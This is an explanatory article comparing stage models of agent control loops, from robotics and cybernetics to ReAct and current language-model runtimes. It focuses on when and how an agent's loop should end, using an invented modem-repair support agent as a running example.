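# Stage models of autonomous agent loops and when an agent should stop

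## The agent loop and the five ways it can end

An autonomous agent takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, without a person choosing each step. Under loose definitions, both a thermostat and a chatbot that can run programs count. Theories of such systems come from engineering, psychology, robotics and computer science, and many describe the agent's behaviour as a loop in which it observes its situation, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and repeats. A stage model divides this loop into named steps. These steps have received much more attention than how the loop ends, though every agent with a task to finish needs a way to end it.

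### Agent, environment, goal, runtime

*A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) collects ten definitions of "agent", none of which mentions stopping. The widest, from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The environment is everything outside the agent that can affect it or be affected by it. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and software uses communication channels for both sensing and acting. Franklin and Graesser's definition adds that the agent acts over time "so as to effect what it senses in the future". This makes the process a loop, because the agent's actions affect its later inputs.

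An older text comes closer. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock has no goal in this sense because its movement doesn't head toward any particular final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does have a goal. The word "final" suits the torpedo well but a thermostat badly, a difference that will matter below.

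A large language model only produces text, so an agent built on one needs separate software, called the runtime (or "harness"), to run the programs the model requests and decide whether to call it again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the runtime of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime puts the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the runtime executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

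### Feedback and fixed sequences

Feedback is information about the effect of an action that the agent uses to choose the next one. The alternative is to fix the whole sequence of actions beforehand. *Feedback is central to agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car. If the car only has to travel along a known path between two precisely known places, its builders can hard-code every turn. But if there are other vehicles on the road, in positions nobody knows in advance, the hard-coded car will hit one of them. To avoid them, it needs sensors and a rule for steering based on the sensor data.

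Control engineers call the first arrangement open loop and the second closed loop. The lecture slides *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) use cruise control as an example. The driver wants speed *r*, the car is travelling at speed *y*, and the main disturbance is the slope of the road. An open-loop controller plans the throttle and executes the plan whatever the slope. A closed-loop (feedback) controller works from the difference, *e* = *r* − *y*, and gives more throttle when a hill makes *e* grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant the same quantity when they described behaviour controlled by the "margin of error" between an object and its goal.

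They also noticed that an act can have a purpose without being guided by feedback while it happens. A frog striking at a fly has a goal, but the strike is so fast that nerve signals from the eye probably could not reach the muscles in time to correct it, so the frog finds out only afterwards whether it hit the fly.

Feedback helps a system cope with uncertainty, but it can also make the system unstable and let sensor noise affect its behaviour, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback systems. The *Introduction* also explains that a controller that reacts only in proportion to the error does not, on its own, force the error to zero. Engineers add a second term, which accumulates past error, to remove the remaining error. A loop with the simpler controller and the rule "stop when the error is exactly zero" might therefore never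 stop, even when working correctly. The exit condition (the test whose result ends the loop) has to be one that the rest of the loop can satisfy.

The distinction between open and closed loops is less sharp for language-model agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which developers fix the path through the models and tools in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow can still contain checks, and some contain a small loop in which one model criticises another's draft. But because nobody specifies the number or order of an agent's steps in advance, it can't stop by reaching the end of a script and needs some other stopping condition.

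### Four stages and an invented example

Published models divide the loop into different stages. Control engineers divide it into sensing, computation and actuation. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the team behind its coding agent Claude Code, the agent gathers context, takes action, checks its work, repeats if needed and responds. Four stages cover most of what these models describe: sensing, responding, acting with feedback, and disengaging. This division summarises a family of models and is not one author's scheme.

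In this invented example, an internet provider runs a support agent, a language model with tools to test the speed at a customer's end, read and change the modem's settings, update the modem's software, and write to the customer or a colleague. A customer complains that her connection is slow. Her contract promises 50 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and the agent's task is to bring the connection up to that speed.

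*Sensing.* The agent runs a speed test, which measures 12 Mbit/s, and looks up the modem. The modem is on a crowded radio channel, and its software is two years old.

*Responding.* Either could be the cause. The agent picks the channel first, since that change takes seconds and is easy to undo.

*Acting with feedback.* The agent switches the channel and tests again. The speed is now 31 Mbit/s, so the shortfall has fallen from 38 to 19. The agent then updates the software, and the next test shows 53 Mbit/s. A fixed script would have made the same changes for every customer, including those whose problem was a damaged cable.

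*Disengaging.* The agent tells the customer that her connection now meets the contract, then closes the ticket. The runtime does not call the model again.

The boundaries between stages are not sharp. The speed test that checks one action is also the sensing for the next, and in practice it is a single tool call. Dividing the loop into stages still saves memory and computation. *Feedback is central to agency* describes an imaginary car that searches jointly over guesses about the traffic and plans for dealing with it. The car would have to keep all its sensor data indefinitely, search a space as large as the two separate ones multiplied together, and keep repeating the same perceptual calculations. Stages are a convenient way to build and describe many agents, but adaptive behaviour does not require them. The post's other example is a tree, which regrows a lost limb and shifts its roots towards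 water without, as far as anyone knows, searching over plans.

The post also points out that a planning car contains two loops. In the inner loop, a program searches for a good plan for the next few seconds. In the outer loop, the car drives, the traffic reacts, and the program searches again. Each loop needs its own ending. The support agent also has two loops whenever the model reasons for a while before it picks a tool. Deciding that it has thought enough about which setting to change is a different judgement from deciding that the customer's connection is fixed.

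The first three stages do not settle the fourth. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), reviewing the classical theories, observes that feedback control regulates behaviour once a target is active but does not determine whether that target should have become active. Feedback control also does not determine when to stop pursuing the target. The error signal can show that the connection is 19 Mbit/s short, but not whether the last 19 are worth another hour of work, which is a question about the target. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes today's language-model loop as one that repeats "until someone decides the task is done". The vague "someone" is accurate because the decision may be made by the model, the runtime or a person.

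### Goals that finish and goals that do not

An achievement goal, such as "bring this connection up to 50 Mbit/s", is finished once a certain state holds. A maintenance goal is to keep a state going. The usual example, which *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) also gives, is a thermostat, whose goal is to keep the temperature within an acceptable range. It keeps regulating the temperature after the room first gets warm.

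An agent disengages when it ends the pursuit itself, so it can be idle for days and still be engaged. A thermostat in a warm room, for example, leaves the heater off but keeps comparing temperatures, and it will turn the heater back on when the room cools.

Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic distinguish two kinds of agent. Some eventually stop and report that they have fulfilled their task. Others can take on tasks that do not require stopping. For example, a satellite's computer observes the atmosphere for weather forecasts, and its observations are never complete. They count this as a strength, because agents of the second kind can take on more tasks. However, when such a task has no point of completion, something other than success has to end the agent's run.

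Real systems nest achievement goals inside maintenance goals. What Anthropic calls proactive loops start on an event or a schedule, with no person present. Each task ends when its goal is met, but the routine around it runs until somebody turns it off. If the provider had asked its agent to *keep* the customer's speed above 50 Mbit/s, each repair would be an achievement goal inside that maintenance goal, and closing a ticket would end only the repair.

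### Five endings

Agent theorists have long studied the dropping of goals as a subject of its own. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) proposes a general account of goals based on how agents adopt, pursue and drop them. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) covers a family of agent designs based on belief, desire and intention, and distinguishes dropping a goal from aborting, suspending and resuming it. The sorting below groups endings differently so that models from different fields can be compared, and neither paper proposes it.

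| Ending | Why the pursuit ends | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The agent or its runtime judges the goal reached | The last test reads 53 Mbit/s and the agent closes the ticket |
| Abandonment | The goal seems impossible or not worth its cost, or nobody wants it any longer | The old copper line to the house cannot carry more than 35 Mbit/s; the agent explains this and gives up |
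| Hand-over | The agent passes the decision or the task to a person or another system | The fault is in the street cabinet; the agent sends its test results to a field engineer |
| Limit stop | A preset cap on steps, time, tokens or money runs out (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) | The runtime allows 20 tool calls, and after the twentieth the speed is 41 Mbit/s |
| Interruption | Someone or something outside ends the pursuit while the agent would have continued | A supervisor halts all modem changes in the district during an outage |

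Completion here depends on the agent's judgement, which can be wrong. If the agent updates the modem's software, receives the reply "update successful" and closes the ticket without another speed test, the loop has ended in completion even if the connection is no faster. In that case it is a false completion, a claim or signal that the task is done when it is not.

The same software event can also represent different endings. Bolin notes that every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, which marks the loop's termination and may be an answer or a follow-up question. An answer is normally a completion and a question is a hand-over, but in the runtime, both appear as a model that has stopped calling tools. A hand-over can be temporary. Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when blocked, and the loop can resume once the person replies.

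When a customer no longer wants a repair, the task can end in abandonment or interruption, depending on whether the agent's own processing ends it. If she writes that she is moving house next week, and the agent reads this and drops the task, that is abandonment. If she cancels the ticket and the runtime shuts the agent down halfway through the repair, that is an interruption, and the modem may be left partly updated.

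A limit can also come from the model itself, rather than from someone setting it for the task. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, called its context window, and Bolin points out that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in a turn could use it up. Codex avoids a forced end by replacing the long record with a shorter version and continuing.

Anthropic's stop criteria for Claude Code's loops match four of the five endings: the model judges the task complete, it needs more context from the user, it reaches a maximum number of turns, or the user cancels. The list omits abandonment. In the goal-based version, a second model checks the user's condition each time the first tries to stop, and sends it back to work until the condition holds or the turns run out. In the case of the customer with the old copper line, that loop will keep trying settings until it reaches the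 turn limit. A maintenance goal is never complete, so its loop has to end in one of the other four ways.

### Too early and too late

According to Liu (2026) in *When May an Agent Stop?*, an agent that controls its own stopping must decide at every step which action to take next and whether it has already done enough. It can get the second decision wrong by stopping too early, which includes false completion and giving up on a connection that one more change would have fixed. It can also stop too late, or overrun, by continuing to act after the task is done or has become hopeless.

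Overrun often does more harm than wasting some computing. An agent that has repaired the connection but does not recognise this will keep changing settings, and any of those changes can undo the repair. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a mechanical version, in which a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

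The two errors trade off because the agent has to decide on imperfect evidence, since speed readings vary from test to test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a connection still below the required speed passes any single test 20% of the time and a repaired one passes 90% of the time. An agent that runs one test and stops on a pass will stop wrongly on 20% of the bad connections and continue needlessly on 10% of the good ones. If the agent instead requires three passes in a row, and the tests are independent, wrong stops fall to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but needless continuing rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. An agent that never stops would avoid all wrong stops but leave every ticket open.

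Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. With the same three tests and a rule that two must pass, wrong stops come to 10.4% and needless continuing to 2.8%, each lower than with a single test. This requires two more tests per decision, and the figures hold only if the tests are independent. Three readings taken within a minute, at the busiest hour of the evening, provide little more information than one. Liu found a similar pattern in synthetic tasks, where a stricter critic cut premature stops but rejected more finished work, and a checker that required specific evidence for each claim avoided both errors but used more turns and tokens.

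How strict the test for stopping should be depends on how much harm each error would do. If the customer can write back when her connection is still slow, stopping too early does little harm, and one test of the connection may be enough. If she relies on the connection for a medical alarm, the provider should accept a lot of unnecessary testing, though perhaps not unnecessary changes to the modem.

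## The main stage models compared

The best-known stage models come from robotics, military theory, system administration and language-model research. They address different problems, from getting a robot across a room to keeping a server running, and the problem a model addresses usually explains whether its loop has an exit.

### Sense-plan-act

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the three-part control system that most AI researchers thought a mobile robot should have until about 1985. A sensing system turns raw sonar or camera data into a world model, an internal description of the robot's surroundings. A planner uses the world model and a goal to generate a plan. An execution system carries out the plan much as a computer runs a program. Information flows only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and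 planning because execution looked easy.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that operating systems and databases are also real environments in which to study complete agents. The robot models should therefore apply to the invented support agent that has to bring a customer's connection up to 50 Mbit/s, even though it has no motors.

As a sense-plan-act system, the agent runs a speed test and looks up the modem. Its world model now contains a speed of 12 Mbit/s, a crowded channel and old software. The planner produces four steps: switch the channel, update the software, write to the customer, close the ticket. The execution system performs them in order, and the run ends after the last one. This is the right time to stop if the speed has reached 53 Mbit/s by then. But no step measures the speed, so the agent would also close the ticket if the update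 had failed and the speed were still 31 Mbit/s.

Many robots repeated the whole cycle and sensed again after acting. This gives the agent a better way to stop, because on the next pass the planner can find that the goal already holds in the world model and return an empty plan. The agent can also use the planner to decide when to give up. If the world model records that the customer's old copper line cannot carry more than 35 Mbit/s, a planner that searches all the available actions will find that none leads to 50 Mbit/s, and the agent can give up before it touches the modem. Either decision can be wrong if the world model is inaccurate.

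Gat explains how the model and the plan stop matching reality. Planning takes time, and the world may change before the planner finishes. A step can also have an unexpected result, after which the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they don't fit. Roboticists called this "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn. The researcher has to intervene because the plan contains no condition for abandoning it.

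### Brooks's layered control

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem of controlling a robot by behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about without hitting anything, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds maps and plans routes. The levels go up to 7, at which the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Brooks objected to his colleagues' division of the problem into sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control, which required a working version of every piece before the robot could run at all.

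Builders finish and debug the layer for level 0, then add the next layer on top and never alter the first. A higher layer can suppress signals inside a lower one and substitute its own, so Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture. If the higher layer doesn't finish in time, the lower one still produces sensible behaviour.

The layers pursue their goals at the same time, and suppression determines which commands reach the motors. No central planner ranks the goals or marks one as finished. Brooks printed the code of one module, Avoid, which has no final state. It waits in a state named NIL until it receives a heading and a force that represents nearby obstacles. It combines them into a direction, sends a command if the resulting force is large enough to matter, and returns to NIL either way. This endless loop suits a robot that should survive for days, weeks or months without human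 help, since avoiding collisions is a maintenance goal.

Errands were harder for subsumption robots. Gat reports that Herbert, which fetched soda cans in an office, was the high point of subsumption, but there is no record of it ever completing a whole retrieval without a fault. He suggests that the architecture lacked ways to manage complexity.

Reactive designs also keep as little memory as possible, because memories go out of date. Gat points out that a robot may then hit a wall it detected a moment ago because its latest sonar pulse glanced off and returned no echo. A controller without memory also cannot count its failed attempts, so it has no basis for judging that it has tried long enough and should stop.

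The three-layer architectures of the 1990s reintroduced memory. In Gat's version, a controller runs fast feedback loops such as wall-following, a sequencer keeps track of what has happened and selects the next loop, and a deliberator does the slow planning. Gat wants the controller's routines to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they may fail but must detect it. When a wall-following routine detects that it has lost the wall, it can end and hand over to the same robot's sequencer, which can try something else.

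### Boyd's OODA loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, was concerned with competing against an opponent who also adapts. His OODA loop has four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, he was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s and still described the four steps as a simple sequence as late as 1989. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from the same site, dates the sketch with internal paths to June 1995.

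In the diagram printed in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation comes between observation and decision, and combines new information with previous experience, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. Arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" also run from orientation directly to action and back to observation, bypassing the decision. A practised pilot can therefore react to a familiar manoeuvre without stopping to choose, and the pilot's existing beliefs affect where he or she looks next. Other arrows carry feedback from decisions and actions to observation.

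In his OODA loop, Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". The action tests the actor's understanding of the situation, but a pilot can understand a fight perfectly and still lose it. A fight ends when one side wins, withdraws or can't continue, but the diagram shows none of these outcomes and has no arrow leading out of the loop. Slightly East of New describes OODA as a picture of how a living system, such as a person or a company, interacts with its surroundings. Such a system carries on after any particular task, so anyone who uses OODA to organise work on a support ticket has to add an exit condition.

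### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, wanted robot programs to respond continuously to their inputs, as an electrical circuit does, while staying easy to write. "Teleo" refers to the goal and "reactive" to changing circumstances. In its simplest form, such a program is an ordered list of rules:

*K*₁ → *a*₁, *K*₂ → *a*₂, …, *K*ₘ → *a*ₘ

Each *K* is a condition on the sensor readings or on the robot's model of the world, and each *a* is an action. The robot always performs the action for the first true condition from the top. Actions can be open-ended, such as "move" rather than "move forward one metre", in which case they stop only when their condition is no longer the first true one.

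The programmer works backwards from the goal. *K*₁ is the goal, and *a*₁ is the null action. *K*₂ is the weakest condition under which *a*₂ will normally bring about *K*₁. Every later action should likewise bring about some condition higher in the list, which Nilsson calls the regression property. If every possible situation also satisfies at least one condition in the list, he calls the program universal. A universal program always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors, and it tolerates occasional errors because the robot continues from whatever situation it is in.

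A small program for the support agent could have three rules:

1. The speed is at least 50 Mbit/s → do nothing.
2. The channel is clear and the software is old → update the software.
3. Anything else → switch the channel.

At the start the speed is 12 and the channel is crowded, so only the third condition holds and the agent switches the channel. The speed rises to 31. Now the channel is clear but the software is still old, so the agent updates the software. The speed reaches 53 and the first condition becomes true, so the agent does nothing.

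But the agent hasn't exited. If a neighbour's new router crowds the channel that evening and the speed drops to 38, the first condition becomes false and the agent switches the channel again, without a new ticket. Nilsson observed the same behaviour in simulated robots that built structures from bars. A robot was inactive while its goal held and became active whenever the goal failed. If another robot had done part of the work, the first robot carried on from there. He called this behaviour homeostatic, a term also used for how a body regulates its temperature. He also wrote that he had assumed goals of achievement, but his programs treat them as maintenance goals, because the goal condition only determines whether to act now.

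A programmer can get something close to an exit by choosing a goal that is hard to undo. Suppose the top rule becomes "the ticket is closed → do nothing", and the next rule closes the ticket once the speed is at least 50. If the speed later drops, the program keeps checking its conditions, but the agent won't touch the modem again unless someone reopens the ticket.

On the old copper line, the speed stays at 35 after the agent updates the software. Only the third rule then applies, so the agent switches channels forever. Nilsson's guarantee doesn't cover this case because no available action leads to 50, so the list lacks the regression property. He accepts that some environments might never let an agent achieve its goal, but his scheme has no built-in rule for abandoning a goal. The programmer would have to add one, for example by keeping a count of attempts in the world model.

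Subgoals, by contrast, end easily. One of Nilsson's navigation programs steers around an obstacle by heading for an intermediate point. The robot continuously checks the conditions at every level of the program, so it drops the intermediate point and heads for the destination as soon as a direct path opens up.

Because the method requires so much checking, Nilsson recommends it only where computation is fast compared with events in the environment. A speed test takes several seconds and uses the customer's bandwidth, so the support agent would have to test at intervals. Readings that hover around 50 would also keep switching the agent on and off. For his robots, Nilsson assumes some hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping. The support agent could likewise start work below 45 and stop above 50.

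### MAPE-K

IBM's work on "autonomic computing" began with a warning in 2001 that computer systems with tens of millions of lines of code were becoming too complex for people to manage. It aimed to have systems manage themselves according to objectives set by administrators. Lecture slides from IBM (2004) describe the central component, the autonomic manager, as a "configuration of automated functions". The four functions are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and they all use a shared store of knowledge, the K in the model's name, MAPE-K.

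*Distributed Control Loop Patterns* (2008) defines the loop's four functions. Monitoring looks for symptoms in the managed resource, which may be hardware or software. Analysis examines the symptoms and requests a change, planning works out how to make it, and execution carries out the plan. For example, if a database responds slowly, the manager might find that the database is short of memory, plan a larger allocation and apply it.

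According to O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing*, the MAPE-K loop takes corrective action whenever the current state differs from the desired one. When the two match, the manager changes nothing and keeps monitoring, as a teleo-reactive program does. Test-operate-test-exit, a model from psychology, exits at that point instead. A MAPE-K manager runs until an administrator switches it off or retires the resource. This makes MAPE-K a natural design for a system that monitors all of the provider's modems day and night, but each repair needs a stopping condition from outside the loop.

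### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines two abilities of language models that researchers had mostly studied separately: reasoning in words and choosing actions. At each step *t*, the model has a context *c*ₜ containing the earlier observations and actions, and it chooses its next action from a set *A*. *ReAct* enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the model can express in language. An item from *L*, called a "thought", adds to the context but has no effect on the environment, so it produces no observation, unlike a search or any other item from *A*.

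In ReAct, the model alternated between thought, action and observation on question-answering tasks. Yao and colleagues gave it three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. The model ends the run by generating the finishing action, just as it would generate a search, and no separate test checks whether the answer is right. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still presents ReAct with the same three actions.

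A ReAct version of the support agent makes the same repair, writing a thought before each tool call. After the software update, it tests the speed once more, observes 53, reasons that this satisfies the contract, and calls the finishing action with a message for the customer. The loop does not require that last test, so a false completion is possible.

With the copper line, the model can infer from repeated readings near 35 that the line is the limit, and finish with that explanation. The runtime receives the same action whether the model gives up this way or completes the repair. Similarly, in FEVER, a fact-checking test used in the 2022 experiments, "not enough info" is a possible answer, so a model can finish properly without having found any evidence.

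Yao and colleagues also limited runs to seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia passages, and five on FEVER. Allowing more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the runs that reached a correct answer on HotpotQA, and 1.33% on FEVER, used every step allowed. The limits also ended runs in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, a frequent error specific to ReAct.

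When a run reached the limit without an answer, the researchers had the model answer several times by reasoning alone and took the majority answer. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy from 27.4% to 35.1%. Most of the gain must come from the voting, which scored 33.4% without any searches, but the result shows that a system can continue a task after reaching the limit if it has another method to try.

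### Current language-model loops

Newer descriptions keep the cycle but change the steps. In Anthropic's guide for Claude Code, the agent gathers context, acts and checks its work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the steps as plan, act, observe and repeat.

Checking is a more demanding step than observing. The support agent observes when it reads "update successful" and checks when it runs another speed test. Checks are more useful in some fields than in others. Reid and colleagues say that agents do well in software engineering because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where verification requires a qualified person. These steps don't determine when the loop should stop. Current software handles that through signals between the model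 and the runtime.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, has the longest list of stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these, and an agent may repeat action selection, execution and observation many times within one plan. Shahriar and colleagues use the stages to show where attacks take effect. They find that most attacks target reasoning and action selection, and the fewest target reflection.

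In this model, the result of reflection goes back to reasoning and starts the next cycle. Reflection has no exit, even though it is where the agent evaluates its own output before finalising a response. The surrounding software, which is outside all eight stages, decides whether the agent continues or stops. The survey would therefore have no specific stage for an attack that made an agent stop too early or never stop.

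### The models side by side

| Model | Sensing | Responding | Feedback | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-plan-act | Sensor data become a world model | The planner generates a complete plan | None during the plan; a repeated cycle senses again afterwards | The plan has no steps left |
| Brooks's layers | Each layer reads the sensors it needs | Layers run in parallel and higher ones can override lower ones | Continuous | None |
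| OODA | Observe | Orient and decide, or orient alone | From decisions, actions and the environment back to observation | None |
| Teleo-reactive program | Continuous checking of all conditions | The first rule with a true condition | Continuous | None; the agent is idle while the goal holds |
| MAPE-K | Monitor | Analyse, plan | Monitoring continues after each change | None; monitoring continues when no change is needed |
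| ReAct | Observations from tools | Thought, then action | Each observation joins the context | The model calls the finishing action, or the steps run out |
| Gather-act-verify | Gather context | The model chooses an action | The agent checks its work | The model gives its response, or the runtime or user ends the run |
| Eight-stage loop | Perception, retrieval | Reasoning, planning, action selection | Observation, reflection | No stage for it; the surrounding software decides |

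Brooks's layers, OODA, teleo-reactive programs and MAPE-K have no step that ends the loop. This is not a defect for a robot that should keep running for months or a program that manages a server. The eight-stage loop also lacks such a step, which matters more because it describes agents that have tasks to finish.

### Whether the stages can be separated

A stage model is most useful to an engineer who can build, test or replace one stage without disturbing the rest. Brooks doubted that robot builders could do this with the usual chain from sensing to motor control. To improve one stage, they must either keep its interfaces to the neighbouring stages unchanged or change those stages too.

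Brooks did not reject stages altogether. He conceded that building a single layer requires the traditional division "to some extent", and objected mainly to using one division for every perception and every behaviour. Gat thinks this makes the break with tradition look smaller than it was, because the layers in Brooks's examples are networks of simple machines joined by wires. Yet the Avoid module still senses, responds and acts within a few lines of code. It waits for input, works out a direction in a state that Brooks named "plan", and issues a command. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that the rejection of central control is what distinguishes Brooks's proposal. On that reading, his robots go through the stages in many places at once.

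Upper layers also interfere with the inner workings of lower ones. Gat quotes a critic, Hartley, who found that, as a result, even a small change to a low-level behaviour meant redesigning the whole controller. Some behaviour may also need more than layers of reactions. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argues that theories of perception, learning and control still need representations. Recognising that a goal is hopeless plausibly needs them too, since the current sensor readings alone rarely show it.

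A more recent challenge comes from *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares language-model agents with brains. In a brain, the parts that make predictions are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. A language-model agent has a much sharper boundary, because its tools, memory format, retry rules and stopping criteria are in the runtime, outside the trained model. The paper calls this boundary the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body.

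Even with this boundary, the model and the runtime are not independent. The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime phrases its prompts and describes its tools. The boundary also moves as developers train models on whole runs of tool use and reward the outcome. The model can then learn when to stop or retry, which the runtime's rules used to determine.

The best defence of stage models is that sensing, responding, acting with feedback and disengaging are functions, which describe what has to happen but not which component does it. One component can serve several functions, as the speed test does, and a function can move to another component and still be recognisable. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* itself relies on this when it distinguishes "exogenous" control, outside the model, from "endogenous" control, inside it, since the comparison only makes sense if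 stopping is the same function in both places.

This defence works for stage models as descriptions, but it makes them somewhat less useful in practice. If two functions share a component, an engineer may be unable to inspect or replace one without the other. The four-stage model of human-automation interaction lets designers automate each stage to a different degree, but this requires points where a person can step in between stages.

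A visible step may also contribute less than its name suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on sequential decision-making tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It found that ReAct's performance came from the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from alternating reasoning with action or from the content of the reasoning. The tested models learned the format from a few examples, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason and use tools.

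Where the stopping function sits affects who can control it. If the support agent's runtime has a limit of 20 tool calls, the provider can read that number in the code and change it quickly. If the model has learned when to stop, the provider has no such number to read. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* says that moving control into the model makes tests of its internal stopping criteria more important. To test them, the provider would run the agent on many tickets, including some with copper lines that can never reach 50 Mbit/s, and record when it gives up.

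## Exit tests and rules for dropping a goal

The simplest rule for ending a loop is to stop when the agent reaches its goal. In 1960 three psychologists built a general model of behaviour on that rule, and later theorists added conditions under which an agent should drop a goal. These conditions differ between theories, and most theories don't specify how sure an agent must be that a condition holds before acting on it.

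### Test, operate, test, exit

Behaviourism, which explained behaviour as learned responses to stimuli, dominated psychology in the 1950s. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) argued that some organising process must come between stimulus and response. They proposed a feedback loop called TOTE (test-operate-test-exit) as the basic unit of behaviour. A person tests whether a goal has been met. If it hasn't, the person acts to achieve it and tests again, leaving the loop once the test succeeds.

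The standard example is hammering a nail. According to TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, a summary from the University of Geneva, the exit test is whether the nail is flush with the surface. If the nail still sticks up, the carpenter checks whether the hammer is raised, raises it if necessary, strikes the nail and tests it again. A nail that needs three blows fails the test three times and passes on the fourth.

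Each operation can contain TOTE units. Raising the hammer is a loop that ends when the hammer is up, and hammering can itself be one operation in the loop of hanging a picture. If the nail takes three blows, the loop for raising the hammer ends three times before the hammering loop ends.

The invented support agent follows the same pattern if it tests the customer's connection, changes a setting, and repeats this until a test first shows 50 Mbit/s or more, then exits the loop. After that, it doesn't respond to a drop in speed unless somebody opens a new ticket.

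Suppose there is a steel plate behind the plaster. The nail can't go in any further, so it never passes the test, and a carpenter who followed the basic unit exactly would hammer forever. TECFA describes the cycle as repeating until the goal is "achieved or abandoned", so TOTE as taught includes abandoning a goal. But the basic unit tests only for success, and the decision to abandon the goal has to come from outside it.

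When one loop is nested inside another, the outer loop's exit test doesn't automatically stop the inner loop. Suppose a carpenter is hammering a nail to hang a picture, and the nail won't go in. If the loops run strictly in turn, the carpenter tests whether the picture is hanging only after the hammering ends, which it never does. The hammering loop needs either a second exit condition, such as "the nail hasn't moved in the last five blows", or a monitor that runs alongside it and can interrupt it. Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs end subgoals in the second way.

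A test for success can also pass for the wrong reason. A carpenter who only checks whether the nail head sticks out will stop hammering if the nail bends flat against the wall. This is a false completion, because the loop has ended as designed but the nail hasn't been driven in.

### Control that continues after success

Also in 1960, William Powers and two colleagues published a feedback theory of behaviour that has no exit. The central claim of the theory, now known as perceptual control theory, is that people vary their actions to control what they perceive. In one task Powers modelled, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target on a screen. If *p* is the perceived distance between cursor and target and *r* is the distance the person wants, the error is *e* = *r* − *p*. The model moves the cursor at a speed of *G* × *e*, where *G* is a constant. With a short delay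 for perception, the model reproduces a person's cursor movements to within 4% of their range.

When the cursor is level with the target, *e* is zero and the cursor stops, but the equations still apply, so the cursor moves again as soon as the target does. In a TOTE unit, the person would have left the loop as soon as the two were level.

In a psychology textbook, Robertson and Powers describe behaviour as a hierarchy of negative-feedback loops in which the output of higher loops sets the reference values of lower ones. A carpenter hanging a picture therefore stops controlling the height of the nail when the picture-hanging loop no longer sets a reference value for it. This means a subgoal can end after failure as well as after success. The highest loop can't end this way because it has no loop above it to change its target.

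Researchers who use the theory test whether someone is still pursuing a goal by gently disturbing a variable and watching whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. An engineer could do the same with a support agent that seems to have finished, by slowing the connection slightly. If the agent starts changing modem settings, it was idle but had not dropped the goal.

### Giving up on low expectations

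The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier also describe behaviour as feedback control, but in their account people can leave a failing loop. Someone who meets an obstacle may pause and estimate the chance of success. They go back to work, often with more effort, if the estimate is high enough, and disengage otherwise.

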